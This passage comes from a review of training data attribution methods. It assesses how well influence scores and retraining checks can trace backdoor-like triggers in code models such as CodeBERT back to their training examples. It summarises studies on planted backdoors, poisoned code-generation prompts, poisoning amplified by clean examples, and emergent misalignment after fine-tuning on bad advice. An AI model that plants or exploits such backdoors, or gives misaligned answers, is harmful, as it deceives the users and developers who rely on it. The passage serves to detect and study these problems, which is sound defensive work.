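A common check on influence scores is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). In the version that *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) describes for text, researchers train 100 models on random halves of the data. They use the influence scores to predict each model's output on a test case, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs. A score of 1 means the two rankings match exactly, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

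*MathaMAGICal* (Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues, 2026) tested MAGIC on small language models that learned arithmetic from scratch. The computation broke down over a complete run of 30,518 steps because the running derivative grew by 0.4 to 0.5% per step. Over the whole run, that growth would multiply the derivative by at least 10⁵², more than ordinary 32-bit numbers can hold. Capping its size gave finite scores, but the LDS was only 0.17 and 0.22 with two seeds. The method worked very well over short stretches, with an LDS between 0.86 and 0.99 in four windows of 100 steps. Plain gradient similarity at a single checkpoint scored near zero on the same test.

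Fine-tuning CodeBERT on defect detection takes about 3,400 steps, much longer than these windows. In one test with a smaller model, attribution failed with windows of 400 steps (LDS of −0.08), though the batch size had changed too. A ranking of training examples for the defect detector therefore shouldn't be trusted until it has been checked by retraining.

Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether the top-ranked examples contain the feature that taught the model a behaviour, which is closer to the question about triggers. They removed all the sentences with a given grammatical construction or fact, retrained the model, and kept only the test cases that the retrained model got wrong. In the best case, 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained the construction. The figure was at most 30% for reflexives such as "himself" and at most 35% for facts. For facts learned from Wikipedia, 66%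 of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects. By analogy, a search for the source of a link between `filename` and "file" might return many functions that contain only one of the two words.

A keyword search found the reflexives perfectly, and it would also find every function that contains `filename`. Attribution is more useful when the tester doesn't know which feature the examples share, or wants to know which of the 9,218 functions containing `filename` mattered most.

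These checks are expensive. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), another study of grammar, reports that validating its attributions by retraining took about 5,700 GPU-hours.

### Code models, backdoors and bad advice

Nobody appears to have traced a natural trigger in a code model to its training examples, but several studies come close. *Towards Using Data-Influence Methods to Detect Noisy Samples in Source Code Corpora* (2022) ranked training code by influence, removed the examples that seemed most harmful and retrained the model. *Which Data Attributes Stimulate Math and Code Reasoning?* (2025) scored the fine-tuning data of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to identify examples that make correct answers more likely, and found that code examples also helped with maths.

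Quinzan, Munir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions*, used the formula on three code models with 3 to 7 billion weights. They measured how far a model's weights would have to move to fit its own answers to a batch of prompts. An unusually large movement suggests that someone has mixed in prompts designed to produce insecure code, but it doesn't identify any training examples. When such prompts made up a moderate to high share of a batch, the method ranked contaminated batches above clean ones up to 98% of the time.

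*Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* (2024) reports that influence functions found planted backdoor examples well when there was one trigger, but much less well as the number of different triggers grew. Comparing the model's internal representations worked better. That advantage may not carry over to natural triggers, which disturb CodeBERT's representations much less than planted ones do.

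The most thorough retraining tests concern emergent misalignment. Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026), in *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight model on 5,900 examples of bad career advice, after which about 45% of its answers to general questions were misaligned. They scored each example's influence on this behaviour, removed a fifth of the data and retrained 12 times for each way of choosing that fifth:

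| Examples removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random 20% | about 45% |
| Most influential 20% | about 40% |
| Least influential 20% | almost 55% |

The scores are evidently informative, because the two selections moved the rate in opposite directions. They also captured more than a classifier that rated how harmful each example was. But removing the fifth of examples scored as worst still left most of the misbehaviour, so no small set of examples was responsible for it. Scores computed on one model also worked less well for filtering another model's data. The teams' examples were advice, so the result may differ for insecure code.

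### When many examples share the work

Attribution is least reliable when the cause is spread over many similar examples, which is probably common for natural triggers. If a hundred projects contain the same file, leaving out one copy changes almost nothing because the other 99 remain. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) proves that, in a simple model where one example is enough to teach each pattern, any example with a duplicate has a leave-one-out value of exactly zero. The Shapley value instead averages an example's contribution over every possible order of adding the data. In the same model, it divides a pattern's value equally among its copies, so each of a hundred copies receives 1%. Adding up the copies' values recovers the whole, but calculating them requires many more training runs or another approximation.

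Adding up influence scores doesn't solve the problem. In the invented detector, the predicted change in b from removing all 300 functions with `filename` is

270 × (−0.0037) + 30 × 0.033 ≈ 0

The formula predicts no effect because the gradients from the training examples cancel at the minimum. But training without these functions would leave b at its starting value of 0, and the trigger would not exist. The formula is reliable only for small changes to the data, and leaving out these functions removes all the data that determines b.

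Koh, Ang and colleagues (2019), in *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects*, found that the predicted effects of removing groups of training examples often correlated well with the actual effects, even when the predicted magnitudes were badly wrong. They also showed that this correlation need not hold. It may be enough for choosing which group to test first, but confirming that group's effect still requires retraining without it.

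Relevant examples are also harder to find when many of them teach the same thing. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 4-billion-weight model on invented facts, such as a function that always returns the same value. They varied how many differently worded documents stated each fact and measured what share of those documents each attribution method recovered. When the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, TRAK's share fell from about 90% to under 10%, and EK-FAC's fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents that looked like the test question reduced TRAK's share to nearly zero.

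Part of the problem is the factor 1 − p, which shrinks the usual gradient as the probability p that the model assigns to the correct token rises. Once the model has learned a fact well, the document that taught it produces only a very small gradient. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document, which raised the share recovered by 35 to 72 percentage points. This should help most with heavily copied code, which models predict with high confidence.

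Triggers made of several tokens are also harder to trace. In `align_FN_loads_sam_filename`, the training functions that made CodeBERT respond to `loads` may be quite different from those that made it respond to `filename`, and one ranking for the whole name would mix them. A tester could compute a separate contrast for each token by removing it from the name, but the results needn't add up to the effect of the whole trigger, because the full combination may not appear in any training function.

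Examples without the trigger can also contribute to a backdoor. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that a small set of poisoned examples could fail to create a backdoor on its own but create a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. The clean examples make the trigger, rather than the task or format, the feature that predicts the bad behaviour. A search limited to functions containing `filename` could therefore miss part of the cause.

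### Data and procedures that the scores leave out

An attribution method ranks whatever examples it receives, even if none of them caused the behaviour. For CodeBERT's trigger `Token_word_TYPE_Operation_Choice`, it would rank some fine-tuning functions highest although none of them contains `Choice`. When a developer keeps the pre-training data secret, outsiders can't search it, and a public substitute can't show which of the secret documents had an effect. Quinzan and colleagues used a public code collection, The Stack v2, as a substitute, but only to estimate the curvature.

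*MathaMAGICal* shows that influence scores for one training phase can miss a large effect of an earlier phase. After the same 800 steps of arithmetic training, a model pre-trained on code solved 130 of 200 test problems, while one pre-trained on web text solved 26. The influence scores for the arithmetic phase predicted the results of retraining almost perfectly for both models, with an LDS above 0.99. But they cover only the arithmetic examples, so they can't explain the difference between the models.

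*Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) extends the influence function formula to pre-training followed by fine-tuning, for cases where both datasets are available. *TuCo* (2025) points out that existing work on influence functions doesn't extend directly to reinforcement learning. The model writes its own training examples during reinforcement learning, so leaving one out would also change later ones.

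The scores also estimate what would happen with different data and the same training settings, so they can't separate the effect of the data from that of the settings. The scores themselves depend on the settings. When Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues scored the same blocks of text under other seeds, batch sizes or optimisers, the rankings were almost unrelated, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.09. An example that ranks high in one run may therefore be unimportant in the next. Patterns for whole types of training text did carry over, which suggests looking for causes among groups of examples.

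### Removing groups and comparing checkpoints

Group removal takes out all the examples of one kind and retrains. *MathaMAGICal* includes a good example. The team continued training from a checkpoint at which the model was just beginning to solve the test problems, deleted one kind of arithmetic text at a time, and compared the results with deleting as many blocks at random. Each condition had three seeds:

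| Text removed | Problems solved out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Random blocks | 148 |
| Worked examples | 0 |
| Single arithmetic facts | 126 |
| Code traces | 139 |
| Descriptions in words | 144 |

The worked examples had an average influence score close to zero because some helped the model and others harmed it. But removing them all stopped the model from learning the task, perhaps partly because the test problems had the same format as the examples.

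The random control matters because removing data also leaves the model less to learn from. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) trained one code model on a Python dataset and another on the same dataset after a scanner had filtered out functions with detectable vulnerabilities. They conclude that secure training data is important. Comparison with a third model, trained after removing the same number of functions at random, would have shown how much of the difference came from the vulnerabilities.

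Group removal depends on guessing which examples belong together, and too narrow a guess can wrongly rule out the data as a cause. When Sindlinger and colleagues removed the sentences that supported particular facts, accuracy on those facts fell by less than 4 points, from about 20%. The model may have got many of the answers from related facts or from general patterns in the text. For `filename`, an experimenter might have to change `file_name` and `fname` too before the association disappeared. Experimenters could use influence scores to choose such groups, then test the choice by removing those examples.

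Comparing checkpoints helps narrow down when a model learned a trigger. If the trigger already works before fine-tuning, the fine-tuning data didn't create it. If it first works between two saved checkpoints, its immediate cause lies in that stretch of training, where influence scores are also most accurate, though earlier data may have prepared the model for it. *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution* (Lee, Smith and colleagues, 2025) shows that an example's influence can peak or even change sign as a model moves between stages of learning, so scores from the final checkpoint may be a poor guide to how a trigger began.

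Timing is less helpful when the model trains on the same data several times, as CodeBERT does in fine-tuning, because every example recurs in each pass. But checkpoints also let an experimenter test the training procedure, which influence scores don't. The experimenter could restart from the last checkpoint before the trigger appears and continue with the same examples in the same order, once with the original learning rate and once with a lower one. Repeating both runs with several seeds for the remaining randomness would show whether the learning rate affects when or whether the trigger forms.
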